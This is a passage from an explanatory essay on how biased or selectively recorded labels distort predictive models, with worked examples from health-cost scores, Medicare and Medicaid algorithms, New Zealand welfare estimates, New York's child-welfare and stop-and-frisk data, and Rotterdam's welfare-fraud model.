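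Two later methods aim to catch an unsuitable label before anyone uses the model. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) estimate how much data a model would need to learn the patterns in each group. They tried this on the cost example with only 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half white. With total cost as the label, the Black and white patients in the high-risk group differed clearly. With chronic conditions as the label, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

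The other method is a statistical test by Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. The builder names one or more outcomes that the model ought to predict and one that it must not, such as race. The test adjusts the scores to suit each outcome, then compares the model's errors. The model passes only if it predicts every intended outcome better than the forbidden one. A model for university admissions passed when the forbidden outcome was gender but not when it was race. For a child-welfare model, the forbidden outcome could be past contact with social services, because critics suspect that such models simply flag the families with the most contact. A model may be valid even if it does not pass, and passing shows only that it predicts the intended outcomes better than the one forbidden outcome the builder chose.

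### Where cost is still the label

Researchers have continued to build cost models since 2019. *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models* (2025) presents one that learns from insurance claims. The paper says that American health care puts much effort into finding patients with high "costs or needs" for programmes that reduce costs, wording that makes cost and need sound nearly interchangeable. The study does at least check the model's performance separately for patients with different severities of need.

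The largest current use may be in Medicare, the American public insurance mainly for people over 65. The government pays private Medicare Advantage plans a sum for each member, adjusted by a formula that predicts spending from age, sex and diagnoses. Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, rebuilt the formula with data on 4.4 million people in the traditional public scheme. Black and white beneficiaries both averaged 1.4 diagnosed conditions that count towards payment, but Medicare spent an average of $7,734 on Black beneficiaries and $8,557 on white beneficiaries.

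The rebuilt formula predicted $691 more for the average Black beneficiary than Medicare had spent. Judged against past spending, this is an overpayment, and it could make Black members profitable for a plan. But past spending is a poor standard if Black patients received too little care. Reitsma and colleagues therefore estimated that Medicare would have spent $518 more on the average Black beneficiary if it had treated Black beneficiaries like white ones of the same age and sex, in the same county and with as many diagnoses. They built two formulas that added this amount to payments, and each explained almost as much of the variation in spending as the original. However, the extra money would go to the plans, and the formula alone can't ensure that they spend it on Black patients. The study also excluded people who had both Medicare and Medicaid, which left out many of the poorest beneficiaries.

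Medicaid is the public insurance for people on low incomes. A 2025 law requires states, by January 2027, to make many adults work, study or volunteer to keep it, but exempts the "medically frail". States look for frail people in claims data. Basu and Berkowitz (2026) report in *Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms* that most of the states' methods derive from tools that predicted death or spending. In a simulation of 17 states, these methods identified an average of 31 per cent of adults with a disability, and only 14 per cent in Florida and Arizona. A disabled person who has rarely seen a doctor has few claims, and so can look fit for work and lose Medicaid.

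These figures are estimates, not counts of real decisions. Based on earlier research, Basu and Berkowitz assumed that claims data reveal 72 per cent of eligible white adults and 58 per cent of eligible Black adults, so the racial gap they estimated comes partly from that assumption. They also counted anyone who reported a disability, a broader group than the states mean by "frail".

None of these studies examines the workings of a current care-management score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, though hospitals use many such scores. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 65 per cent of the more than 2,400 American hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models, and 79 per cent of those used them to find high-risk outpatients. Only 44 per cent of the hospitals with models had tested them for bias. A bias test might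 not help much if it compares a cost model's predictions with actual costs.

### New Zealand's estimates of lifetime welfare cost

A government can also predict what a person will cost in benefits over a lifetime. In 2012 New Zealand's minister for social development, Paula Bennett, announced that experts had put the lifetime cost of the country's current beneficiaries at $78 billion (in New Zealand dollars, like all the sums below). Bennett (2012) said in *Investment approach refocuses entire welfare system* that the government would use such estimates to invest support "where it will make the biggest difference". Politicians called this approach "social investment".

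The actuarial firm Taylor Fry produced the estimates each year. For everyone who had received income support during the year, it added up the expected benefit payments and related expenses until retirement, giving less weight to later payments. In *Valuation of the Benefit System for Working-age Adults*, Greenfield, Miller and colleagues put the total at $68.4 billion in June 2015, for about 555,000 people. They also gave averages for groups, including these.

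| Group | People | Average future cost | Expected years on a benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Work-ready jobseekers, under a year on benefit | 44,527 | $94,000 | 9.7 |
| People on long-term support for a health condition or disability | 87,113 | $177,000 | 12.7 |
| Sole parents whose youngest child is under 3 | 26,232 | $210,000 | 15.9 |
| Young parents under 19 | 1,086 | $214,000 | 16.9 |

Young adults whose parents had received benefits for most of their teenage years had an average future cost $63,000 higher than those whose parents had received none. Contact with child-protection or youth-justice services was associated with an extra $47,000. Among beneficiaries of all ages, a criminal conviction was associated with an extra $37,000. Greenfield and colleagues interpret these patterns as signs of family vulnerability. A reader who believes in a culture of poverty could as easily interpret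 them as signs of a habit that parents pass on, and the averages alone are not enough to decide between the two interpretations.

The economist Simon Chapple doubted that a high predicted cost would bring claimants help, as it was supposed to. The ministry judged its welfare agency by whether the total predicted cost, the "forward liability", fell. In *Forward Liability and Welfare Reform in New Zealand* (2013), Chapple argued that this target measured the wrong thing. A benefit payment moves money from taxpayers to claimants, so its cost to the country as a whole is the loss that taxation causes, which the Treasury usually puts at 20 cents in the dollar. The forward liability instead counts the whole payment as a cost, and leaves out the security the payment gives the claimant and the wages a former claimant earns.

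Chapple illustrates this with a training course that takes a year and costs $20,000. The trainee receives a $15,000 benefit during the course, then leaves welfare for a job that pays $30,000. Over two years, the liability is $30,000 without the course and $35,000 with it, so an agency trying to lower its liability will refuse to pay for it. Yet the course passes a cost-benefit analysis, because the trainee's $30,000 in wages exceeds the $20,000 cost of the course plus about $1,000 in harm from raising another $5,000 in tax.

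The liability also falls when people do not claim a benefit they are entitled to. An agency could therefore improve its results by making benefits difficult to claim, and Chapple thought it would have a reason to do so. This resembles the hospital's problem, because an unclaimed benefit, like a treatment a patient never gets, lowers the recorded cost without reducing the need.

The New Zealand Initiative's *Labour should not ditch National's welfare measure* defends the measure by arguing that long-term estimates discourage governments from writing off groups as "too hard", such as people with convictions. The point is fair, because expensive help for a few people is easy to cut when governments budget only a year ahead. But long-term estimates of wages or health would serve this purpose as well as estimates of benefit payments.

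By 2015 the actuaries credited welfare reform and management with cutting the liability by a cumulative $12 billion, and a year later the Ministry of Social Development put the figure at $13.7 billion. Neither figure measures how many people were better off. As Chapple points out, people also leave benefits because they emigrate, find a partner or go to prison. The policy did not outlast the National government, which lost power in 2017. Nicola Willis, a later National minister, set out to revive social investment, according to an article on NZCity.

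### The Dunedin study of costly adults

The New Zealand valuation started with people who were already on benefits. Caspi, Houts and colleagues (2016) asked in *A small segment of the population with large economic burden* whether costly adults could have been identified in early childhood. The Dunedin study has followed 1,037 people born in one New Zealand city in 1972–3, and the researchers linked its data to participants' government and medical records up to age 38.

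The researchers counted eight things: months on welfare benefits, years in which participants' children lived without their biological father, cigarettes, excess weight, nights in hospital, prescriptions, injury claims and criminal convictions. For each, they called the top fifth of people "high-cost". Twenty-two per cent of the cohort belonged to three or more of these groups. They accounted for 81 per cent of the convictions, 78 per cent of the prescriptions, 66 per cent of the welfare benefits and 57 per cent of the hospital nights. Another 30 per cent belonged to none of the groups.

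The size of the segment is less striking than it sounds. If eight unrelated groups each contained a fifth of the cohort, about 20 per cent of people would be in three or more of them by chance. But only 17 per cent would be in none. The real figure is 30 per cent, which suggests that the problems cluster in the same people.

Family poverty, maltreatment, low IQ and weak self-control in childhood together predicted membership of the segment with an AUC of 0.87. A 45-minute examination of language, movement, intelligence and behaviour at the age of three gave an AUC of 0.79. These values are high for forecasts over three decades, but they come from comparing people in three or more high-cost groups with people in none. The comparison leaves out the 48 per cent in between, whom an agency would also have to score. Predictions of a single outcome were weaker, with AUCs from 0.61 for excess weight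 to 0.78 for welfare.

Caspi and colleagues wanted their results to support early help. They argue that the costliest adults started life behind everyone else, that there is "no merit in blaming the victim", and that effective help for such children could repay its cost many times over. They also warn that people often stigmatise groups defined in this way. One of them told King's College London that the purpose was to show that all children need a lot of resources, not to complicate children's lives.

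A critic can accept these intentions and still object to the label. Like Dugdale's table, it counts what people use but not what they contribute. A woman who raises three children alone and works part-time appears in it only through her benefits and the children's absent father. The researchers also did not convert any of the outcomes into money, and an absent father is not a public expense in the way a night in hospital is. They reply that they did not choose what counts as a burden, because early-help policies already try to reduce these outcomes. That explains the list, but an official who sees "high-cost" beside a three-year-old's name may not know where the label came from. An insurer, or a school with limited places, could use the same score to turn the child away.

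The label is also an uncertain guide for the researchers' purpose. Staff running a programme with limited places need to know which children would gain most from it, and those may not be the children with the highest predicted cost. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems that offer care to the patients with the highest scores are assuming that those patients will gain most from it. The Dunedin study could not test this assumption, because it followed children without offering them any programme. Caspi and colleagues suggest randomised trials, which could compare high-scoring children who receive help with similar children who do not.

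## Checking how the records were made

A score can mislead even when a team chooses a label that sounds exactly like its target, such as "serious neglect". A case of neglect enters the records only if somebody notices it and reports it. The number of recorded cases therefore depends on how closely people watch each family and how they interpret what they see, as well as on how often neglect happens, which is all the agency wants to predict. If scrutiny or interpretation differs between groups, the result is label bias, a gap between label and target that varies by group.

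In two hypothetical districts of 10,000 households each, serious neglect occurs in 4 per cent of households. In the richer district, officials record a quarter of the true cases. In the poorer one, families have more contact with police, public clinics and benefit offices, and officials record half. Officials there also mistake poverty for neglect in 1 per cent of the households without serious neglect, for example when a visitor finds an empty fridge the day before a benefit payment.

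| | Richer district | Poorer district |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Households with serious neglect | 400 | 400 |
| True cases on record | 100 | 200 |
| Mistaken cases on record | 0 | 96 (1% of 9,600) |
| All cases on record | 100 | 296 |
| Recorded rate | 1.0% | 2.96% |

A model that fits these records perfectly scores the poorer district about three times as high as the richer one. Closer watching alone would have doubled the score, and the mistakes account for the rest.

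Incomplete records do not always cause this problem. If officials in both districts recorded a quarter of the true cases and made no mistakes, both recorded rates would be 1.0 per cent. Those rates would be far too low, but they would correctly show that the districts are equal.

An analyst can calculate the true rate from the recorded one with two more numbers. Let p be the true rate, s the share of true cases that officials record, and f the share of other households that they record by mistake. The recorded rate r is sp + f(1 − p), so p = (r − f)/(s − f). For the poorer district this gives (0.0296 − 0.01)/(0.5 − 0.01), or 0.04, which is the correct rate. But s and f do not appear in the records. An analyst who assumed that officials in both districts catch half the true cases and make no mistakes would calculate true rates of 2 and 5.9 per cent, and those assumptions fit the recorded totals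 just as well.

An agency can estimate some of these errors by asking reviewers to reread a random sample of files without knowing which district each came from. Good reviewers would find that about a third of the poorer district's recorded cases were mistakes. They could not find the 300 true cases missing from the richer district's files or the 200 missing from the poorer district's. To estimate those, the agency needs information from outside its records, such as a confidential survey.

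### When an extra input makes the score worse

When the label is biased, adding an input to a model can make its predictions of the true outcome worse. Builders often assume that an extra input can only help, because the fitting method will ignore a useless one. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that adding an input generally does harm if, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, it is associated with a higher rate of the label but a lower rate of the true outcome, or the reverse.

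Their main example is arrest, which is used as a measure of crime. If two people have the same arrest record, the one from the more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because an offence there is more likely to lead to arrest. That person is also more likely to be arrested again, so a model that knows the neighbourhood will raise the score of the person who offends less.

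The same thing happens in the two invented districts. Suppose neglect continues into the following year wherever it exists, and officials record it at the same rates as before, whether or not they recorded it the first time.

| Household | Chance of actual neglect | Chance of a record next year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poorer district, earlier record | 68% | 34% |
| Richer district, earlier record | 100% | 25% |
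| Poorer district, no earlier record | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Richer district, no earlier record | 3.0% | 0.8% |

A model that uses the district wrongly ranks the poorer household above the richer one in both pairs. A model that uses only the earlier record at least correctly ranks households with a record above those without one.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested whether leaving out location improves predictions of reoffending, using data on 25,918 felony arrests in one American county. The data included rearrests, but nobody knows who actually reoffended, so the researchers simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. Leaving out location gave better predictions if people arrested in heavily policed areas reoffended less than others of the same age and record, while including it gave better predictions if they reoffended sufficiently more. Nobody can tell from the arrest data which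 assumption is right.

Health data allow a firmer test because they include a measure of illness. The team trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the hospital records that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. One model had 150 inputs, including past costs and demographics, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. The model with fewer inputs found more patients with at least three chronic diseases, regardless of how many places the programme had.

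### New York City's child-welfare model

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) has used a risk score since May 2018 to choose which open investigations senior staff should review. The better-known tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is used earlier, when staff decide whether to investigate. The Markup, an investigative news outlet, obtained ACS's technical audit of its model through a public records request. *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (The Markup, 2025) reports that the model had 279 inputs, including the family's neighbourhood, the mother's age, the number and ages of siblings, the caretaker's physical and mental health, and the number of calls about the child and their length in minutes.

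The Markup reports that ACS built the model on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. Building a model also requires cases without that outcome. *Using Predictive Analytics to Inform Child Welfare Preventive Services* (Weiner and Chor, 2019), a set of slides, describes the full set of about 200,000 children in investigations that ended in those two years, 5.7 per cent of whom had the outcome.

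The city's latest disclosure, NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), defines "severe harm" as a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months, rather than a medical finding. For a child to count, somebody has to make an allegation and a caseworker has to uphold it. The threshold for the first step is low, since the state hotline passes on any report that "could reasonably constitute" abuse or neglect if true, according to Legal Services NYC (2025). The sociologist Kelley Fong describes investigations that involve several home visits and questions about many parts of family life, so one call can produce many records.

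The label excludes neglect. A caseworker is less likely to mistake poverty for a beating than for neglect, so f is probably smaller here than in the two districts. But abuse in a closely watched family is still more likely to reach the hotline. The Markup also reports that injuries to Black children can attract more scrutiny than similar injuries to white children.

Judgements about poverty can still enter the score through the inputs. *New York's Use of AI for Family Policing*, a strongly critical Defector article, lists "financial resource management" as one input and whether a parent is "unable/unwilling" to meet a child's basic needs for food, clothing, shelter or medical care as another. The second input gives the same value to a poor parent who cannot afford food and a neglectful parent who can afford it but withholds it.

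Caseworkers make many of these judgements during visits that parents may be afraid to refuse. *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (Washington, 2025) draws on interviews with thirteen Black parents in the city. One of them, "Kassy", went to a police station three months after giving birth to report that her child's father had assaulted her. The officer reported her to the child-abuse hotline, and ACS workers came to her home that night and told her to undress her baby. They found no maltreatment. But according to Defector, the model counts past ACS involvement even when investigators found nothing, so asking the police for help could raise a mother's score.

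### What the agency's audit found about race

Weiner and Chor's 2019 list of inputs included the child's race. The version in the audit did not use race explicitly, but did use "variables that may act as partial proxies for race (e.g., geography)", such as the borough and community district. The agency acknowledged in the audit that its training data probably contained "some implicit and systemic biases", because it investigates some families at disproportionate rates. Defector quotes the audit as having "found substantial variation across race/ethnic groups", which the agency attributed partly to these biases and partly to genuine differences. It is unclear from the quotation whether the scores, the outcomes or the errors varied.

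The audit nevertheless concluded that the model predicted past harm better than the agency's earlier criteria, such as whether a child was under one year old or a caretaker had abused drugs. This helps if the agency can review only a few hundred cases a month and would otherwise choose them by a cruder rule. Most of the chosen cases will still be false alarms. At one threshold in Weiner and Chor's slides, the model flags half the children with the outcome and 12 per cent of those without it. Among 1,000 children, that means about 28 correct flags and 113 incorrect ones.

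An ACS spokesperson told The Markup that audits check whether the model performs similarly for every racial group and gives similar scores to children with similar histories. Neither check can rule out label bias. The first measures how well the model's predictions match recorded outcomes, and a model of the two invented districts would match its records perfectly. As for the second, two children with similar recorded histories may have had different lives if officials watched one family more closely than the other.

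ACS has since retrained the model, which no longer relies only on data from 2013 and 2014. The 2026 disclosure describes 815,284 observations from investigations that closed between 2012 and 2022. It describes the inputs only as the agency's own data on past and current involvement with child welfare, so it doesn't show whether the model still uses the two inputs about money and basic needs. ACS retrained the model partly to keep up with changes in policy, and the larger dataset may help with that. But the new cases came from the same kinds of callers, hotline operators and caseworkers as the old ones.

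The disclosure also covers other ACS models, and comparing their labels shows which ones depend most on an official's opinion of the parents.

| Model | First used | Label | Who creates the record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe harm | 2018 | Substantiated physical or sexual abuse within 24 months | A caller, a hotline operator and a caseworker |
| Family Team Conference | 2025 | An "indicated" investigation, meaning one that caseworkers uphold, within 24 months | A caller, a hotline operator and a caseworker |
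| Housing Prioritization | 2023 | The family applies and qualifies for a homeless shelter within 12 months | The family and a shelter official |

The Family Team Conference model should be checked most closely, because an indicated investigation can be about neglect. Defector reports that 75 per cent of ACS cases in 2023 alleged neglect alone. The housing label does not require anyone to judge a parent's conduct, but it misses families who stay with relatives instead of applying for shelter.

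### Closer watching or higher risk?

People report Black families to ACS at seven times the rate of white families, according to The Markup. Researchers disagree about how much of such gaps comes from closer watching and how much from a higher risk of maltreatment.

The most extensive evidence for higher risk comes from national data. In *Racial/Ethnic Differences in Child Protective Services Reporting, Substantiation and Placement* (2023), Drake, Jones and colleagues compared the Black-white gap in reports with gaps in measures that do not depend on child-protection agencies. They reasoned that if people over-reported Black families in particular, the gap in reports would be wider than the gaps in poverty or infant deaths, but it was narrower. From 2005 to 2019, the report rate for Black children was less than twice the rate for white children, while the corresponding ratios for child poverty,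 single-parent families, teenage births and adults without a high-school degree were between 2 and about 3. The ratios for infant death, homicide and very premature birth were also higher than for reports.

The comparison with poverty is weaker evidence than it seems, because if people mistake poverty for neglect, they will report poor families more often even when those families are no more likely to maltreat their children. Deaths are better evidence because they don't rely on a caller's opinion, but infant deaths also depend on medical care, and homicides are a poor measure of neglect.

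The study's figures on Hispanic children are a better argument against the mistaken-poverty explanation. Hispanic children were more than twice as likely as white children to be poor, but the two groups were reported at about the same rate. If callers treated poverty itself as neglect, Hispanic families should have been reported far more often. Drake and colleagues link the similar rates to the fairly good health of recent immigrants despite their poverty. The rates may also be similar because some immigrant families avoid public services, so fewer officials see them.

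The study also found that agencies were somewhat less likely to uphold a report about a Black child. In 2017 the odds were 0.82 times those for a white child, after adjustment for age, sex, type of maltreatment, type of reporter and local income. The researchers take this as evidence against bias in how agencies handle reports. But the same result would be expected if people report Black families on weaker grounds, because fewer of those reports would hold up.

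Those who emphasise closer watching point to who makes the reports. *Family surveillance* (Edwards, 2019) found that police make about a fifth of the reports that agencies investigate, and that they make more in counties with high arrest rates. This fits the example of the two districts, although counties with many arrests may also have more maltreatment. A lawyer at the New York Civil Liberties Union told The Markup that ACS has offices in only some neighbourhoods, which skews its data.

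ACS also commissioned a study of racial equity that drew on the views of the agency's own staff, *Racial Equity Participatory Action Research & System Audit* (wallace, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020). Defector quotes its finding that "symptoms of poverty are frequently punished as signs of neglect". Caseworkers are well placed to see such mistakes, but their accounts do not show how many there are.

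Some researchers had claimed, in one form of the surveillance argument, that contact with mental-health or social-service professionals inflates reports of child maltreatment by 50 per cent or more. Drake, Jonson-Reid and Kim tested this claim in *Surveillance bias in child maltreatment*, using 825,763 national records and more detailed data on 7,185 cases from one region. In their subtitle, they call the matter "a tempest in a teapot". Even if they are right about therapists and social workers, police may still watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others.

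The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts, who wants to abolish the present child-welfare system, may disagree with Drake less about the numbers than about whether investigating families is a good response to them. Child Welfare Monitor's *Torn apart*, a hostile review of her book, notes that she does not claim that racial bias in the system, rather than different levels of maltreatment, explains the overrepresentation of Black children. Drake and colleagues call for action on segregation and poverty, and they accept that people may over-report children of every race. Their comparison would not detect a tendency to over-report poor families in general, which matters more for a model that marks poor families as unfit.

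The national figures also don't settle the question for New York City, where the gap in reports is far wider. Suppose maltreatment were 2.5 times as common among Black children as among white children, roughly the national ratio for deaths that agencies attribute to maltreatment. A national report ratio of 2 would then mean that people report maltreatment slightly less often when the child is Black (2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8). New York's ratio of 7 would mean that closer watching and mistakes together make the gap in reports 2.8 times the true gap (7 ÷ 2.5 = 2.8). Nobody has shown that the 2.5 figure applies in New York, where the income gap between Black and white families may be wider than elsewhere.

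Builders can check their records before researchers agree. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend measuring the true outcome for at least a small sample or, where that is impossible, simulating it under a range of plausible assumptions. In New York, a team could adjust the recorded rates using factors from 0.8 to 2.8 and see which families move above or below the threshold for review.

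## When biased past decisions pass into a model and when they do not

Past decisions can distort a model even if every record is correct, because they determined whose outcomes became known. Police learn whether a pedestrian is carrying contraband only if they search that person. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) calls such data selectively labelled and lists examples from medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing, credit and auditing. The main example in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for the hearing only if the judge releases the defendant.

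The common saying "bias in, bias out" means that a model trained on the records of prejudiced officials will be prejudiced too. *Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) tests this with a mathematical model of police searches. In this analysis, the saying holds for two common ways of training on such records. With a third, the more prejudiced the police are against a group, the lower the trained model scores that group.

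### Three models from the same searches

Suppose that police stop 100 people from each of two groups. In each group, half behave suspiciously. Contraband is carried by 40 per cent of the suspicious people and 10 per cent of the others, so the true rate is 25 per cent in both groups. Police search only the suspicious people in group A but, out of prejudice, search everyone in group B. They find contraband on 20 of the 50 people they search in group A and on 25 of the 100 in group B. The data include each person's group and the result of each search, but not how anyone behaved.

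| Label | People in the training data | Score for A | Score for B | Score for B if police had treated it like A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contraband found | Only those searched | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Searched | Everyone stopped | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Searched and contraband found | Everyone stopped | 20% | 25% | 20% |

Prejudice lowered group B's score in the first model and raised it in the other two. The first model's error is in group A's score, which is too high at 40 per cent because police searched only the riskier half of that group. A force that used this model to search everyone scoring above 30 per cent would search all of group A and nobody in group B.

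The second model predicts what officers do, not what they find. Builders often use past human judgments as labels when the true outcome is hard to obtain. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) gives hiring decisions and ratings of past applicants as examples. It examines models that take applications in the form of embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes from text. The embeddings revealed applicants' gender even after explicit mentions of it were removed. Under certain conditions, a model trained on such embeddings is guaranteed to repeat the bias in the old decisions.

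The third model treats everyone the police did not search as carrying nothing. The data for the invented child-welfare districts had the same fault, because households without a record counted as free of neglect.

### The three results in symbols

The pattern does not depend on these particular numbers. In Rambachan and Roth's model, each person has recorded characteristics X, such as age and the location of the stop, and characteristics U that the officer sees but does not record. R is 1 for people in the group that faces prejudice and 0 for everyone else. Y is 1 if the person carries contraband, and S is 1 if the officer searches them.

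An officer gains 1 from finding contraband and pays a cost c for each search. A prejudiced officer also gains τ from searching someone with R = 1. Economists call this taste-based discrimination, though τ can also stand for a difference in costs or a mistaken belief. The officer searches whenever

E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR.

The left side is the chance of contraband given everything the officer can see. If c is 0.25 and τ is 0.2, the threshold is 0.25 for group A and 0.05 for group B. Officers then search only the suspicious people in group A and everyone in group B, as in the example.

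Rambachan and Roth prove three results about what happens to the scores of the group with R = 1 as τ grows:

- E[Y | X, R = 1, S = 1], the chance of contraband among those searched, never rises. A lower threshold brings in people who are less likely to carry contraband than anyone police were already searching, so the average falls or stays the same.
- E[S | X, R = 1], the chance of being searched, never falls, because a lower threshold can only add searches.
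- E[YS | X, R = 1], the chance of a search that finds something, never falls either, because an extra search may add a find but cannot remove one.

The other group's scores stay the same throughout. Rambachan and Roth call the first result bias reversal and the other two bias inheritance.

They argue that if a search rule trained on prejudiced officers' results is unfair to Black pedestrians, the same rule trained on unprejudiced officers' results would be even more unfair, because it would search more Black pedestrians and the same white pedestrians. They do not conclude that a model with reversed bias is fair. The argument is correct within their model, but both rules learn from people whom officers had reasons to search. A rule trained on random searches would avoid that problem and, in the example, give both groups the correct 25 per cent.

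The reversal also occurs when prejudice keeps people out of the data. A lender who demands more of poor applicants will lend only to the safest of them, and those borrowers will repay unusually well. A model trained on their repayments will therefore rate poor applicants more highly than if the lender had been fair. It will also overestimate how many of them can repay, and the error grows with the prejudice. By the same logic, if a college lowers its entry standard for a group, the students it admits from that group will on average do worse than others with the same recorded characteristics, and a model trained on their results may mark down the group's later applicants.

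### When the reversal fails

The first result assumes that officers record the outcome without bias. Suppose police invent evidence against 15 of the 75 people in group B who carry nothing. The data will then contain 40 finds in 100 searches, the same rate as in group A, so the reversal disappears. Ignoring evidence against group A can have a larger effect. If officers overlook 10 of their 20 finds in that group, its score drops to 20 per cent, below group B's 25 per cent.

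The bias passes into the model only if officers also used information missing from the data. If the data described behaviour, the model would score suspicious people at 40 per cent in either group and unsuspicious people in group B at 10 per cent, however prejudiced the police were. It would have no cases of unsuspicious people in group A, so its scores for them would be guesses. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail with selective labels, even if the data contain everything the decision-maker saw. One such correction gives extra weight to people who resemble the missing ones, which fails if the data contain nobody like them.

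The form of the prejudice matters too. Rambachan and Roth show that the first result still holds when officers make random errors of judgement, under a mild condition on how the errors are distributed. But they warn that discrimination based on stereotypes, or on judgements that are less accurate for one group, may have different effects. For example, a loan officer might understand an employee's payslips but not a market trader's accounts. Suppose that in each group half the applicants have a 90 per cent chance of repaying and half have a 50 per cent chance. The officer lends to the better half of the employees but, unable to tell the traders apart, lends to a random half of them. Of those who get loans, 90 per cent of the employees repay but only 70 per cent of the traders do. A model trained on these repayments gives traders lower scores, although applicants in the two groups are equally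 likely to repay. The bias passes into the model even though the officer wishes traders no harm and lends to the same share of both groups. This kind of bias may describe lenders' treatment of poor applicants better than simple dislike does.

Finally, the first result assumes that the model uses group membership, which the law may forbid. If the data contain no trace of the group, everyone in the search example gets the same score of 30 per cent (45 finds in 150 searches). If the other inputs reveal the group perfectly, the reversal is as strong as before. If they reveal it only partly, the effect can favour either group. When the extra people whom prejudiced officers search resemble group A on paper, the searches that find nothing can lower group A's scores more than group B's. With this kind of training data, inputs that reveal race can help the disadvantaged group, although such inputs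 usually worry assessors.

### A simulation with New York's stop-and-frisk data

Rambachan and Roth tested their results on records from New York City's Stop, Question and Frisk programme, under which police stopped people on the street and searched some of them. The data for 2008 to 2013 cover over 4 million stops and over 350,000 searches, and include whether police found contraband in each search. The researchers used only stops of white and Black pedestrians that led to a search.

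They treated age, gender, build, time and place as the recorded characteristics X, and the officer's stated reason for the stop, such as "carrying a suspicious object", as U, the information a model builder would not have. They then split the searches at random into two parts and fitted a logistic regression on the first part to predict contraband from X, U and race.

They used those predictions to "undo" half the searches in the second part, treating people below a threshold as though police had never searched them. They set a lower threshold for Black pedestrians than for white ones, and varied the gap to simulate different levels of police prejudice. The number of searches stayed the same, but the Black share of them ranged from 80 to 95 per cent. At each level of prejudice, the researchers trained the three kinds of model without the officer's stated reason and counted how many Black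 pedestrians each one placed in the top half of predicted risk.

All three results matched the predictions. As the prejudice increased, the model trained on search results placed fewer Black pedestrians in the top half, while the models trained on "searched" and on "searched and found" placed more.

The simulation shows that the effects can occur with realistic inputs and limited data, which the proofs do not cover. It is weaker evidence about real policing because the researchers created the prejudice themselves, in the form their theory assumes, and accepted the police record of what each search found. The real officers may also have been prejudiced in choosing whom to search, so the starting data may already have been biased.

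### How Rotterdam chose its past fraud cases

Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model used the first of the three set-ups. According to the city government's project report, *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2018), the model's builders started from lists of investigations carried out in 2015. The model learned to predict whether investigators would find something unlawful about a person's benefit, using data only from people the city had investigated.

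The newsroom Lighthouse Reports reconstructed the version used in 2020 and 2021. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (2023) that the city gave them the code and the trained model, and released the training data by accident. The past cases in that data came from random samples, anonymous tips, earlier rounds of the model, and "theme" investigations of everyone in a category, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the training data had a recorded irregularity, compared with about 21 per cent of those the city investigated at random.

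If the city had selected every group in the same way, this gap might have raised all the scores without much effect on the ranking. Braun and colleagues suggest why the ranking could also be wrong. Suppose that the city investigates 100 men and 100 women who are equally honest on average, and that investigators find irregularities in 60 per cent of cases prompted by tips and 20 per cent of theme investigations. If tips prompt 20 of the men's cases and 60 of the women's, and the rest are theme investigations, investigators will find irregularities in 28 of the men and 44 of the women. The model will learn to score women as riskier. Braun and colleagues did not know which groups were affected, because the data do not show how the city selected each person.

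Prejudice in choosing whom to investigate, by contrast, would probably have lowered migrant mothers' scores, according to Rambachan and Roth's first result. If officials had investigated these mothers on weaker grounds than other people, they would have found fewer irregularities per investigation. Braun and colleagues compare Rotterdam to a model that learns sentence lengths from judges who are harsher on Hispanic defendants, but that model predicts the judges' own decisions, which is the second set-up.

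Yet Rotterdam's model scored migrant mothers high. To measure the effect of a trait, the journalists made copies of the training data, changed the trait for everyone in each copy, and counted how many people scored above the threshold for the riskiest tenth. People with poor Dutch crossed the threshold 2.2 times as often as the same people with good Dutch, and women 1.25 times as often as men. When the journalists changed several traits together, migrant mothers crossed it more than five times as often as single Dutch men. In the unaltered data, the model flagged people with financial problems more than twice as often as people without them.

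One possible reason is that the label "unlawful" was broad. Welfare recipients must report changes in their finances and living situation, and the label covered a range of failures to do so. Someone with children, flatmates and debts may have more changes to report and so more chances to make a mistake. A high score could then reflect those circumstances more than any intention to cheat.

Investigators may also have investigated some people more thoroughly than others. In some cases they only checked documents, while in others they visited the home and reportedly counted toothbrushes. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage Ontwikkeling algoritme heronderzoeken (Pilotfase)* (2023) states that officials investigate everyone in the same way and do not know how the city selected a person. That is a useful safeguard, but officials can still hear how well someone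 speaks Dutch, which could influence how they investigate.

The training data included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. Age was still the most important input, and younger people got higher scores. Rambachan and Roth's proofs assume unlimited data, so they are no reassurance about a group this small. The journalists could not tell which of these explanations was right, because the city withheld the labels.

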